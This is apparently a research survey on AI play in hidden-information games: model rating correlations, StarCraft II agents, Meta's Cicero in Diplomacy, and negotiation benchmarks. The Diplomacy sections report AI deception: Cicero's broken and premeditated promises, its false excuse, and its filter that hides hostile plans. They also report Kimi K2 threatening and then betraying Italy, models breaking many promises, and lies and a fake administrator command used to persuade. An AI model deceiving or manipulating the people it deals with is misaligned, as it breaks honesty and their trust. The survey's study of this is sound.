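| Dark Hex | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Word Association | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Coin Game | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Bargaining | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
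| Poker | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

The Word Association row covers 26 models because Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 have no rating in that game. Every other row covers the same 28 models.

The models' results in Dark Hex correlate with their results in the open-board games as strongly as the open-board results correlate with one another. Dark Hex's correlation with chess is 0.80, higher than that of any other open-board game. Dark Hex players can't see their opponent's stones, so hiding part of the state is not enough to substantially change how the models rank.

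There is also little sign that these games share a general skill at handling hidden information. Poker has a correlation of 0.26 with Dark Hex and 0.39 with Bargaining, and the correlation between Dark Hex and Bargaining is 0.36. A model's rank in chess predicts its rank in Dark Hex far better than its rank in poker does.

One likely reason is that Dark Hex relies mostly on board-game skills. The researchers asked 15 experts to rate how much each game requires various skills, from 0 to 5. Dark Hex scored 4.25 for planning and 3.50 for spatial reasoning, compared with 2.93 and 0.80 for poker, though only four of the experts rated Dark Hex and their ratings agreed poorly. The two games also differ in how a player learns what is hidden. A Dark Hex player who tries to play on an occupied cell learns for certain that a stone is there and can work out from the shape of the board where others are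 likely to be, while a poker player can only make inferences from the opponent's bets.

All of these figures are rough because they come from only 28 models. If those models were a random sample, the 95% intervals would be about −0.05 to 0.64 for chess and poker, 0.22 to 0.79 for chess and checkers, and 0.57 to 0.91 for chess and Dark Hex. The real uncertainty is larger because models from the same company tend to resemble one another. The gap between Dark Hex and poker looks real, but the gap between checkers and poker could easily be due to chance.

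### Two models with almost the same overall rating

In the first set of results, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly identical overall ratings, 247 and 243, but reached them in different ways. The table shows their 378 matches against each other and how much more one wrote per turn when reasoning.

| Game | Opus 5 wins | Draws | Sol wins | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 4 | 0 | 0 | Opus 5, 2.9 times |
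| Four in a Row | 8 | 0 | 2 | Opus 5, 2.1 times |
| Dots and Boxes | 28 | 0 | 8 | Opus 5, 2.8 times |
| Lines of Action | 14 | 1 | 3 | Opus 5, 1.7 times |
| Chess | 0 | 0 | 8 | Opus 5, 1.1 times |
| Dark Hex | 25 | 0 | 15 | Opus 5, 3.0 times |
| Coin Game | 7 | 26 | 7 | Opus 5, 3.0 times |
| Poker | 82 | 0 | 118 | Sol, 2.2 times |
| Bargaining | 2 | 12 | 8 | Sol, 2.1 times |

The researchers conclude that Opus 5 is better at planning and spatial reasoning, and that Sol is better at reasoning about beliefs and other players. Most of the results fit this conclusion, and the poker score is about two and a half standard deviations from an even split. But Sol won every game of chess, and Opus 5 came out ahead in Dark Hex, though its 25–15 score could be luck. The models' strengths don't divide according to whether a game has hidden information.

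Differences in reasoning length, shown in the last column, may also explain the results. In seven of the nine games, the model that reasoned at greater length also won more matches, though in the Coin Game three times as much reasoning gave Opus 5 no advantage. Opus 5 averaged 19,707 tokens of reasoning per turn in Lines of Action and only 844 in poker. It may have lost at poker partly because it reasoned so little, or it may have reasoned so little because it had less idea of what to calculate. Distinguishing between these explanations would require holding the models' effort constant or varying it for one model at a time.

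Their poker styles also differed, with Opus 5 betting or raising in 49.6% of its actions and Sol in 29.4%. It is hard to tell which style is sounder from matches against a single opponent.

### Hidden cards without an opponent

Poker combines hidden cards with an opponent who wants to exploit the player. The card game Hanabi also has hidden cards, but its players cooperate for a shared score. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and the players have a limited number of hints to tell one another which cards to play.

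A Hanabi player has to work out what cards she might be holding, what her partners know and why a partner chose one hint over another. The game is cooperative, so no one gains by misleading her, and she never needs to bluff or randomise. Playing predictably even helps, because her partners can infer more from each hint. A model that played Hanabi and chess well but poker badly would therefore be struggling with opponents who try to mislead it rather than with hidden cards themselves.

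Game Arena doesn't include Hanabi, but its team games come fairly close. In Word Association, the guesser doesn't know which words to pick, and the only clues come from a teammate who wants to be understood. In the Coin Game, partners have to infer each other's plans from their moves, and the other team plays on a separate board, so it can't interfere. Models' rankings in both games match their rankings in the open-board games almost as closely as the open-board rankings match each other.

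Poker and Bargaining have the lowest averages, and they are the two games where a player has to work out an opponent's secrets from behaviour the opponent controls. The correlations are therefore consistent with the idea that opponents, more than hidden facts, stop skill from carrying over. They are far from proving it, because there are only five games with hidden information, the two lowest differ from the others in many ways, and poker's position depends partly on the two Gemini models. Dealing with an opponent also can't be a single skill, since poker and Bargaining correlate so little with each other.

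### When models did better in games of chance

Two years earlier, language models seemed to have the opposite problem. *GTBENCH* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 on ten games. In most of them, the opponent was a program that used Monte Carlo tree search, evaluating moves by playing out 1,000 sample continuations. The models almost always lost to it at noughts and crosses, Connect Four, Breakthrough and Nim, which involve no hidden information or luck. They were much more competitive in games with chance or hidden information, including Kuhn poker, Liar's Dice and a negotiation.

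This doesn't mean the models were good at hidden information. Luck lets a weaker player win more often, as in the 100-hand poker matches, and one of the games of chance, the dice game Pig, has no hidden information. The results also depend on the opponent. Tree search is very strong on a small open board, where it can look ahead to the end of the game, but its usual form plays poorly when cards are hidden.

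Duan and colleagues also compared four ways of prompting the models: answering directly, reasoning step by step (chain of thought), taking a majority vote over five such chains, and exploring and evaluating several lines of reasoning in a tree. The more elaborate methods didn't always help. But the models could write at most 1,024 tokens per answer, and none had been trained to reason at length. Gemini 4 Carbon writes an average of 16,255 tokens per chess move. The 2024 results therefore show that asking for a little reasoning didn't reliably improve a model's play, but they have little bearing on what today's much longer reasoning achieves.

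### Scores that depend on the test software

A limit of 1,024 tokens distorts results more for models that reason at length. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, rechecked their own earlier study of seven models, which had used this limit in four games and an auction. Some models had used up the limit before giving an answer and returned nothing. The software that read the answers then filled in a fixed move without reporting an error, so a model that needed more tokens appeared to have a strange, rigid strategy.

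The error affected every type of game and invalidated the whole profile of one model, Kimi K2. In a game where two players try to say the same word, 35.7% of the recorded moves came from the software. Duan and colleagues probably had less trouble with the same limit, since their models completed at least 90% of games.

The audit also changed the standard for good bluffing. In one of the games, each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns points, but the opponent can challenge it, gaining 4 points for catching a bluff and losing 2 for challenging an honest claim. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated, players with a 1 or a 2 always bluff and the rest are honest. A third of the claims at each level from 3 up are then bluffs, so a challenge earns

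1/3 × 4 − 2/3 × 2 = 0

on average, which leaves the opponent indifferent, as in the one-bet game.

Among players with a 3 or lower, this means a bluffing rate of two thirds. The first version of the study used a target of 34% because the researchers had calculated the equilibrium for payoffs that differed from those in the actual game. A model that bluffed at the correct rate would therefore have seemed to bluff almost twice as often as it should. Excluding invalid answers, the models' bluffing rates ranged from 10.9% to 73.2%.

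Even a valid bluffing rate may depend more on the prompt than on the model. When the researchers described the game in different words, GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 8% to at least 65%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%. A bug in the analysis had led the first version of the study to the opposite conclusion about the effect of wording.

Game Arena's ratings have a similar weakness. After the first set of results, the organisers updated the software that connects models to the games and retested eight models. All eight gained between 21 and 101 points on the combined leaderboard, while the other 15 models' ratings changed by between −27 and +19. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, rising from 46 to 147. That gain is larger than the 68 points that now separate Gemini 4 Carbon in first place from Claude Fable 5.2 in third.

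## StarCraft: a hidden map and a running clock

StarCraft II, a 2010 strategy game, keeps running while a player thinks, unlike a hand of poker. Two players simultaneously mine minerals and gas, spend them on buildings and armies, and try to destroy each other's bases. Each plays one of three species (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) with its own units.

A player sees enemy units and buildings only near her own. The "fog of war" hides the rest, including how many bases the enemy has, which soldiers he is training and where his army is going. *STARDATA* (2017), a paper presenting a dataset of games from the original StarCraft, describes three problems this creates for a player: working out what the fog hides, controlling what she can see, and using the fog to hide her own strategy.

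Players get information by scouting. A worker sent to look at the enemy base isn't mining and may not come back, but seeing one building can reveal the opponent's plan. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which a language model learned that its Zerg opponent had a Roach Warren, the building that lets Zerg players produce ground troops called Roaches. The model inferred that an early attack was likely and ordered defensive buildings. More thinking could improve this kind of inference, but the evidence goes out of date because the opponent keeps building.

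StarCraft keeps running while a player thinks, so her minerals pile up unspent and her soldiers carry on with their last orders. Professionals give hundreds of orders a minute, according to *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

### AlphaStar: Grandmaster play without search

In 2019, DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the top league of human players, with all three species. During play, a neural network took in everything the program had observed since the start of the game and chose the next action without searching ahead.

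In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained the network to predict human players' actions. This training alone put it above 84% of ranked players. The network then improved by playing against a league of other versions of itself.

The league was necessary because StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program that plays only against its latest version may lose the ability to beat older ones. The league therefore kept old versions as opponents and added "exploiters", programs trained to find weaknesses in the others. In smaller-scale tests, adding exploiters raised the main programs from 1,540 to 1,824 Elo.

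During training, the part of the system that estimated who was winning could see both sides' information, though AlphaStar itself never could. In another smaller test, a program trained this way won 82% of its games against a fixed set of opponents, compared with 22% for one trained without the opponent's information.

The researchers limited AlphaStar's speed so that it couldn't win just by clicking faster than a person. Its peak action rate was well below a human's, and it had to move a camera around the map as human players do. Under these conditions, which a professional player approved, it was rated above 99.8% of ranked players.

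A player can therefore handle hidden information at a very high level without searching during the game, if it has done enough computation in training. The best Stratego program also got most of its strength from self-play training, though search added some. We can't tell from AlphaStar's result how much search would have added in StarCraft.

The test also did not directly measure how well opponents could exploit AlphaStar over repeated games, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge. The program played from an anonymous account, so its opponents couldn't prepare for it.

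AlphaStar showed some weaknesses in games against strong humans. In replays that Ma, Mi and colleagues selected, it played Zerg and failed to build anti-aircraft defences before flying raiders called Oracles attacked. In another game, it built anti-aircraft defences against a ground attack. It also produced large numbers of Corruptors, which can't attack ground troops, against an army with very few aircraft. More deliberation might have prevented these mistakes. But the researchers chose the examples to contrast AlphaStar with their language model, which in that comparison played against the game's built-in AI, a much weaker opponent.

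### What happens during 27.6 seconds of thought

*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a current reasoning model takes to respond during a game. In its system, GPT-6 Astra makes plans at medium reasoning effort and another model, JEV, chooses the actions. The median response time was 27.6 seconds for GPT-6 Astra and 0.42 seconds for JEV.

One of the system's wins took 12 minutes 48 seconds on the game clock and 13 minutes 26 seconds in real time. At that rate, 27.6 seconds of thought uses up about 26 seconds of the game. Suppose GPT-6 Astra had been playing alone and had looked at the game at 2:40. Its answer would have arrived at 3:06. In the actual game, the following happened in between:

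| Game clock | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:42 | The system orders research that speeds up reinforcements |
| 2:56 | It has the 400 minerals needed for a second base |
| 2:57 | It orders the base |
| 3:05 | The new base is under construction |

JEV made 701 decisions in this game, or about 24 every 27.6 seconds. A human giving 200 orders a minute would have given 92 in that time. The delay matters even more in a fight, because the average battle in the same study's separate combat tests lasted 14 seconds of game time. A whole battle could begin and end before GPT-6 Astra answered.

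### Language models against the built-in AI

StarCraft II has a built-in AI with ten difficulty levels. Level 7 is the strongest that plays fairly, and level 8 can see more of the map than a normal player. The main studies of language models differ in what the model controls and in whether the game pauses while the model decides.

| System | What the language model controls | Opponent | Wins | Does the game wait? |
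|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextStarCraft II, 2023 | General orders, with scripts controlling the units | Level 5 | GPT-4 Turbo: 12 of 20 | Not in matches against humans |
| StarEvolve, 2025 | Detailed orders to individual units | Levels 6 and 7 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B: 72% and 73% | Not stated |
| Orak, 2025 | A choice of 72 actions | Built-in AI | GPT-4o: 4 of 4; GPT-5: 1 of 4 | Yes |
| JEV-Star, 2026 | General orders, guided by GPT-6 Astra's plans | Levels 5 to 7 | 4 of 4 | No |

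These win rates are not directly comparable because TextStarCraft II (Ma, Mi and colleagues) leaves the details of combat to scripts, while StarEvolve (Shen and colleagues) has to issue more detailed orders. In *LLM-PySC2*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2024) gave language models the full set of actions and concluded that the game was still challenging for them.

None of these studies compares one model at different thinking budgets in StarCraft II, so none isolates what reasoning adds. The closest evidence in TextStarCraft II is a comparison of two prompts for GPT-3.5. The shorter one asked for a brief analysis of the game. The longer one also asked the model to consider the economy and technology, then give suggestions and decisions. With the longer prompt, the win rate rose from 12.5% to 84% at level 4 and from 0% to 50% at level 5. But this prompt also included advice on how to play, so the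 extra analysis may not explain the whole gain.

For real-time games against humans, the researchers used Qwen 1.8B, a small model they had trained to answer without written reasoning. It won five of its ten games against a player in the Gold league and none of its 20 against a professional and a Grandmaster.

Shen and colleagues switched off Qwen3-8B's thinking mode because it took too long. They did test another use of extra computation during play, with checkers that review the model's orders and send bad ones back for correction. With Qwen2.5-7B at level 7, removing the checkers cut the win rate from 55% to 37% and the share of valid decisions from 48% to 19%. As in chess, some of the benefit of extra computation comes from making fewer invalid moves.

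The model also received information that a player would normally have to get by scouting through the fog. One of the written rules in a sample prompt was that the enemy would launch a fierce attack at 3:00.

*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) paused the game while the models thought, but the reasoning models did not do consistently better. Gemini 2.5 Pro won all its games, but so did GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length. DeepSeek-R1 won half of its games, and GPT-5 and o3-mini won a quarter. These win rates imply that each model played only four games. Park and colleagues had also chosen the prompting method that worked best for GPT-4o, so the results are very weak evidence about reasoning.

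### The same models with and without time pressure

*Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison, using a different war game in which language models command armies on a small map with fog of war. The models could think for as long as they liked in the turn-based version, but slow models lost time to act in the real-time version. Two model families included both a thinking model and an "instruct" model, which answers without lengthy reasoning.

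| Model | Win rate, turn-based | Win rate, real time |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100% | 21% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 14% | 34% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 50% | 42% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 23% | 73% |

In both families, the thinking version did better when the game paused for its decisions and worse when the game kept running. The two columns involve different sets of opponents, so versions can be meaningfully compared only within a column.

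Thinking and instruct versions also differ in their training. The turn-based results include one closer comparison, in which Qwen3-8B won 30% of its games with thinking switched on and 8% with it off. This is good evidence that reasoning can help in a game with a hidden map, but it doesn't show whether the model got better at working out what was hidden or just at moving its troops.

Li, Chen and colleagues also found that Qwen3-30B Thinking made fewer errors than the instruct version (19% of commands against 31%) but took far fewer actions (95 per game against 492). GLM-4.6 came first in the real-time ranking, which the researchers attribute partly to the fast servers it ran on. Faster hardware would therefore reduce the time a model loses to thinking without changing how it reasons.

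### Losing to the fog or to the clock

A player can lose because she misjudges what the fog hides or because she acts too late. Researchers can measure how much acting late hurts performance by running the same game with the clock paused and with it running. *AutoPILOT* (2026) does this for a range of video games and attributes the drop in performance to the agent's own delay.

Researchers can measure the effect of the fog by removing it. *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games* (2018) tried this with a rule-based program for the original StarCraft. With normal vision, the program won 61% of its games. When a neural network predicted the enemy's hidden units for it, its average win rate rose to 66%. In control runs, the program received the true numbers of hidden units, and its win rates ranged from 57% to 72%. The extra information had no dramatic effect, perhaps because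 a program with fixed rules can't make much use of it. A language model might use it better, but none of the StarCraft II studies above tests one with the fog on and off.

JEV-Star's one defeat came against a level 8 opponent with a vision advantage. It is a weak example of such a test because it was a single game and the system had also fallen well behind in building an army. Five minutes in, its army was worth 900 resources against the opponent's 1,525.

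Some failures have little to do with the fog or slow responses. When JEV played without GPT-6 Astra's plans, it failed to beat even the level 2 AI in 20 minutes. It could see its own minerals and answered in less than half a second, but it had no plan to save. It kept buying cheaper things and never had more than 335 minerals, so it never built a second base, which costs 400.

With GPT-6 Astra planning, the system saved minerals and had started a second base by about 3:00 in all four wins. Ma, Zhao and colleagues also improved other parts of the system and used stronger opponents, so they can't say how much of the gain came from planning. Still, a decision to save for a base remains useful after 27.6 seconds, unlike an order to dodge an attack.

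*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) found a similar advantage in dividing the work between quick reactions and longer planning. In three simpler games, including Snake, an agent that did both consistently beat agents that did only one as the games became harder and time pressure increased.

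## Diplomacy: hidden intentions and private talks

In the board game Diplomacy, all seven players can see every army and fleet on the map, but they don't know what the others are about to do. Each turn, the players talk privately in pairs and then write their orders in secret. All the orders take effect at once.

Each player in Diplomacy runs one European power on the eve of the First World War, and wins by controlling 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. All units are equally strong, so an army attacking a defended region fails alone but wins two to one with support from a second unit. That unit can belong to another player. Suppose Austria wants to drive a German army out of Bohemia, and Italy promises to support the attack. If Italy orders something else, the attack fails, and Austria finds out only when all the players' orders are revealed. The rules of Diplomacy don't enforce promises,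 whereas deals in most bargaining games are binding.

In Diplomacy, a player's hidden plan can change during a conversation, whereas a poker hand stays the same while the players bet. When Austria talks to Italy, it is often trying to change Italy's plan. A Diplomacy player therefore has to predict a decision that the other side may not have made yet, and try to influence it.

Self-play, which produced the strongest poker and Stratego programs, is also less reliable in Diplomacy. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues point out in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that in a game with cooperation, a program that learns only from itself may settle on habits that no human ally shares, however much computing power it has. Their own self-play program was superhuman at two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly in a version without talking that included several human players.

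### How Cicero predicted the other players

Bakhtin and colleagues built Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, from a small language model and a separate planner. The training data included 40,408 online games with almost 13 million messages between human players.

Cicero's predictions start from an imitation model trained on human games to predict each player's orders from the board and the conversation. On its own, this model is easily misled by false messages. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe a position in which the model, playing England, was about 94% likely to send an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium instead. England had not agreed to this, but the model became 85% likely to send it there. In human games, such thanks usually follow a real agreement,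 so the model had learned to treat them as evidence of one.

The planner corrects for this by assuming that each player wants a good result but also plays much as humans do. It rates a player's strategy as

expected result − λ × distance from the imitation model's prediction,

where λ (lambda) is the penalty for departing from human-like play. If the other players' strategies stay fixed, the best strategy by this measure gives each possible set of orders a probability proportional to

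imitation probability × e^(expected result ÷ λ).

Suppose England has promised to withdraw a fleet. The imitation model gives a 90% chance that it will and a 10% chance that it will attack, and attacking would raise England's expected share of the final score by 5 percentage points. The predicted chance of an attack rises to 15% if λ is 0.1 and to 94% if λ is 0.01. Since England's opportunism is unknown, Cicero repeatedly draws λ from six values, which range from 0.001 to 0.3 before some further scaling. Cicero doesn't directly test whether a message is a lie, but it assigns a higher probability to a broken promise when the other player would gain more by breaking it.

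Cicero considers up to 35 sets of orders per player and repeats this calculation 256 times for each of the other six players. A value network trained by self-play evaluates the resulting positions. Cicero then picks the orders that do best against its predictions, with a slight preference for orders that fit the conversation. Ataraxos also had to keep its search close to a learned strategy, but Cicero does so to keep its predictions realistic for human players.

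### From a plan to a message

Before writing to another player, Cicero chooses orders for itself and for the recipient. For itself, it uses the orders it currently intends to give. For the recipient, it chooses the orders that would help Cicero most among those the recipient might plausibly give. The language model then writes a message that fits both sets of orders. If the plan is for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with Italy's help, the message might ask Italy to support that move.

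Several filters check each message. One rejects nonsense, and another rejects messages that don't fit the plan. A third estimates how each message would change the other players' behaviour and rejects those that would leave Cicero worse off, such as one warning France that Cicero is about to attack.

### Forty games, and what planning added

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league that allowed five minutes of talks per turn. Its opponents did not know they were playing a program. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. In a seven-player game, equally skilled players would average 14.3%. Cicero came second among the 19 players who played at least five games.

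The league games can't show how much of this came from planning, but Brown and colleagues also ran simulated games between versions of the program. The imitation player in the table has no planner and chooses both its orders and the plans behind its messages by copying humans. Each figure is the average score of one player against six identical opponents.

| Single player | Against six imitation players | Against six copies of Cicero |
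|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero, with a value network trained only on human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Cicero, sending no messages and ignoring those it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Cicero, sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Imitation player | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Planning more than doubled the score against imitation players and more than tripled it against copies of Cicero. Part of that gain comes from self-play, which trained the value network the planner relies on. With a value network trained only on human games, most of the gain remains against imitation players, but little more than a third of it remains against copies of Cicero.

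The effect of talking is harder to interpret. Sending more messages helped a lot against imitation players, but their content hardly mattered. A talkative version that wrote without a plan scored 52.0%. Brown and colleagues explain that in human games, frequent friendly messages go along with friendly moves, so the imitation players treat anyone who writes a lot as a friend. The number of messages had almost no effect on copies of Cicero.

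### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". According to *we need to talk about cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, team member Mike Lewis implied in a tweet that Cicero could not deliberately deceive. His colleague Goff wrote from the Reddit account MetaAI_Official that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident.

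*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, disputes this. It lists games in which Cicero broke agreements, including one in which it attacked Russia. It also says that Cicero made one promise it never meant to keep, and calls this premeditated deception. On another occasion, Cicero went offline and later gave a player an excuse involving a girlfriend.

Cicero can break promises without planning to deceive. It recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, so a promise that was true when Cicero made it can be false by the time orders are due. Promises about later turns are even less closely tied to its planning, because Cicero takes its stated plans for those turns from a model of human play instead of the planner. The language model also writes messages that don't fit the plan. Experts found this in about 7% of the 126 unfiltered messages they checked,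 and the filter for such messages catches only about 65% of them.

A transcript shows a promise and the orders that followed, but not what Cicero intended when it wrote the promise. Showing premeditation would require Cicero's plan at that moment. Cicero's excuse about a girlfriend was certainly false, but it probably came from imitating human chat rather than from planning.

The third filter hides hostile plans by design, so it is harder to reconcile with the claim of honesty. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classifies Cicero as deceptive partly for this reason, using a definition based on what a system leads others to accept rather than what its builders wanted. "Largely honest" fairly describes what Cicero said about its current plan, but the stronger claim that it could deceive only by accident does not account for this filter.

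### Strong moves, weak persuasion

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) used 24 new games to measure how often Cicero and humans broke their word, which individual cases can't show. Each game had two to four human players, who knew a program was taking part, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. The final positions are clearer evidence of its strength. Averaged over the seven powers, Cicero finished with 6.0 supply centres and the humans with 3.3.

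To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked the human players to enter their planned orders before each round of talks, and took Cicero's plans from its logs. They counted a player as persuaded if someone suggested an order that was not in the player's original plan and the player then gave it. They counted a commitment as broken if a player agreed to give an order but did not. Software translated the messages into orders and compared them with the orders the players gave.

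| Sender and recipient | Broken commitments, share of messages | Successful attempts to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

Humans persuaded other humans about twice as often as Cicero did. One reason may be that some players ignored Cicero's good suggestions because they came from a program. By the end of a game, the humans were good at telling which opponents were programs, and they marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people.

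Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that humans are more deceptive than Cicero, but this depends on counting broken commitments per message. Cicero wrote almost twice as many messages per game as a human did. Counted per player, the rates are nearly the same, at 1.3 broken commitments per game for each copy of Cicero and 1.4 for each human. The counts are also rough. Only about half of the commitments that the software flagged as broken really were, and it can't distinguish a lie from a change of mind.

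In another 180 games, all seven players were copies of Cicero and only three of them could send messages. The best form of communication gained a player 0.2 more supply centres than sending random messages from old games, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero is good because it was trained on a great deal of Diplomacy and can choose the right moves, but that it struggles to be convincing or duplicitous.

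Talking did help Cicero coordinate with humans. For the league games, Brown and colleagues compared its final orders with those it would have given before any talks. With the final orders, Cicero and another player successfully matched a supporting order to a move 2.6 times per game, up from 2.1 with the earlier ones. Human players did so 3.5 times per game.

### General language models as France

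*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tested general language models with no special training in the game. The software describes the board in words, lists the legal orders and gives each model a private diary. Each tested model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters.

A model's score is the number of years it survives plus the supply centres it holds at the end, with a bonus for winning early. Games stopped in 1925, so a model that survived as France with ten centres scored 35 (25 years plus 10 centres). Of the 12 models with published scores, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came first at 41.2, and the small model Gemma 3 12B came last at 29.4. Larger models generally did better, and scores correlated with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) at 0.65.

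The advantage of reasoning models is less clear. Kimi K2 scored 40.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, scored 38.1, though neither reasoned at length. With margins of about 3 points on each score, none of these three models is clearly better than the others.

Changing the prompt had a large effect. Weak models tended to order their units to hold their positions, which rarely achieves anything. Duffy and colleagues wrote three increasingly aggressive prompts, and in the last they told models that holding never wins. Hold orders fell from 58.9% of Mistral-Small's orders with the original prompt to 24.1% with the last one. Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine games out of ten with the last prompt, up from three. A low score in the main test may therefore partly reflect a lack of basic advice about the game.

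### What counted as a betrayal

Duffy and colleagues also tracked the promises that four models made over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out promises from the messages, and another compared them with the orders that followed. The table shows the share of its promises that each model broke.

| Model | Not to interfere | To defend or not attack | To attack together | To support a unit |
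|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%. These rates aren't comparable with the figure of about 1% that Wongkamjan and colleagues found, which was a share of all messages, including the many that contained no promise.

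Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand the strategic cost of promises and break those that would limit their freedom most. A simpler explanation is that some promises are harder to keep. A model can keep a promise not to interfere by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of support, it has to write a correct order that matches its partner's move. The tested models had 6–14% of their orders rejected as invalid, and weak models in particular rarely used support orders. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some of the apparent betrayals were probably mistakes.

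The private diaries give better evidence of intention. In one game, Kimi K2, playing France, threatened Italy until it met every demand, then invaded anyway. In its diary, Kimi K2 explained how moving an army from Tuscany to Rome would disrupt Italy's position. In another game, against o3, Kimi K2 handed over Constantinople when it could have defended itself, and o3 later eliminated it.

### How humans and models negotiate

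Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label the messages in 4,000 human games for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, giving reasons, building rapport and apologising. Players who used any of these tactics in a given year tended to gain more supply centres that year. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation, at 0.24. After adjustment for message length, discussing moves and building rapport were still associated with gains, while reassurance was associated with losses.

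This doesn't show that the tactics caused the gains. A player with willing allies has more to discuss, and a player may offer reassurance because an alliance is already in trouble.

Li and colleagues then had three models reply to messages from 1,000 points in these games and compared their use of the tactics with that of humans. A version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning was furthest from the human pattern, and ordinary Llama 8B was closer. The researchers suspect that training focused on mathematics and code makes a model less able to negotiate like a human. But Magistral came closest, and it is also a reasoning model, though three times as large. Further training on messages from successful human players brought all three models closer to the human pattern. None of them played a full game, so the study can't show whether a more human style would win more supply centres.

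### Better orders, better talk or better timing?

There is good evidence that reasoning improves a player's orders, but it comes mostly from Cicero's planner. Neither Duffy and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested the same language model with thinking on and off. The closest comparison is between o3 and Kimi K2 in games with and without talking. o3 outscored Kimi K2 by only 0.65 points with talking, but by a statistically significant 3.1 points without it.

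Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with the other players made it reluctant to take their territory. If so, reasoning would be most useful when players only choose moves. However, the results were much noisier when players could talk, and the change in o3's lead is smaller than its standard error. The two models also differ in much more than reasoning.

In one persuasion experiment, Turkey had a single round of talks to win over six hostile powers, all played by Mistral-Small. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, were the best persuaders, while GPT-4.1-mini achieved very little by ordinary means. Again, the models differ in more than reasoning. Lies and apologies worked better than rational argument, and a fake administrator's command shifted opinions more than any of these. Persuasion counted as successful if Mistral-Small stopped listing Turkey as an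 enemy. Wongkamjan and colleagues' stricter definition would require it to change its orders.

A betrayal is well timed if it gains the player more than keeping the promise for another year would have, even after accounting for the loss of trust. Counting broken promises doesn't show whether a betrayal met that test. Cicero could not make the comparison properly because its value network takes only the board as input, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the program did not consider how its messages would affect relationships later in the game.

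Duffy and colleagues tested persuasion by using their software to replay a single turn many times. A similar experiment could test timing by having a model break the same promise in different years and playing each game to the end. Running it with small and large thinking budgets would show whether a model that reasons longer picks a better moment to break the promise.

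## Negotiation over private values

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 for a bicycle, its owner would accept anything from $60, and neither knows the other's limit. Any price in between leaves both better off, with a combined gain of $40, so bargaining is not a zero-sum game. The buyer can do badly by conceding too much and paying $98, or by insisting on $61 until the owner stops negotiating.

Bargaining has no useful equivalent of the guarantee that equilibrium play gives in two-player poker, because the other side can always refuse to make a deal. Deals in most bargaining experiments are binding, so negotiators' main opportunity for dishonesty is to misstate what things are worth to them.

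### A camera, a tent and hidden values

Ann and Ben have to divide a camera and a tent. The camera is worth $80 to Ann and $20 to Ben, and the tent is worth $20 to Ann and $80 to Ben. Each knows only their own values. The efficient split, the one with the highest total value, gives Ann the camera and Ben the tent, for a total of $160. The opposite split is worth $40.

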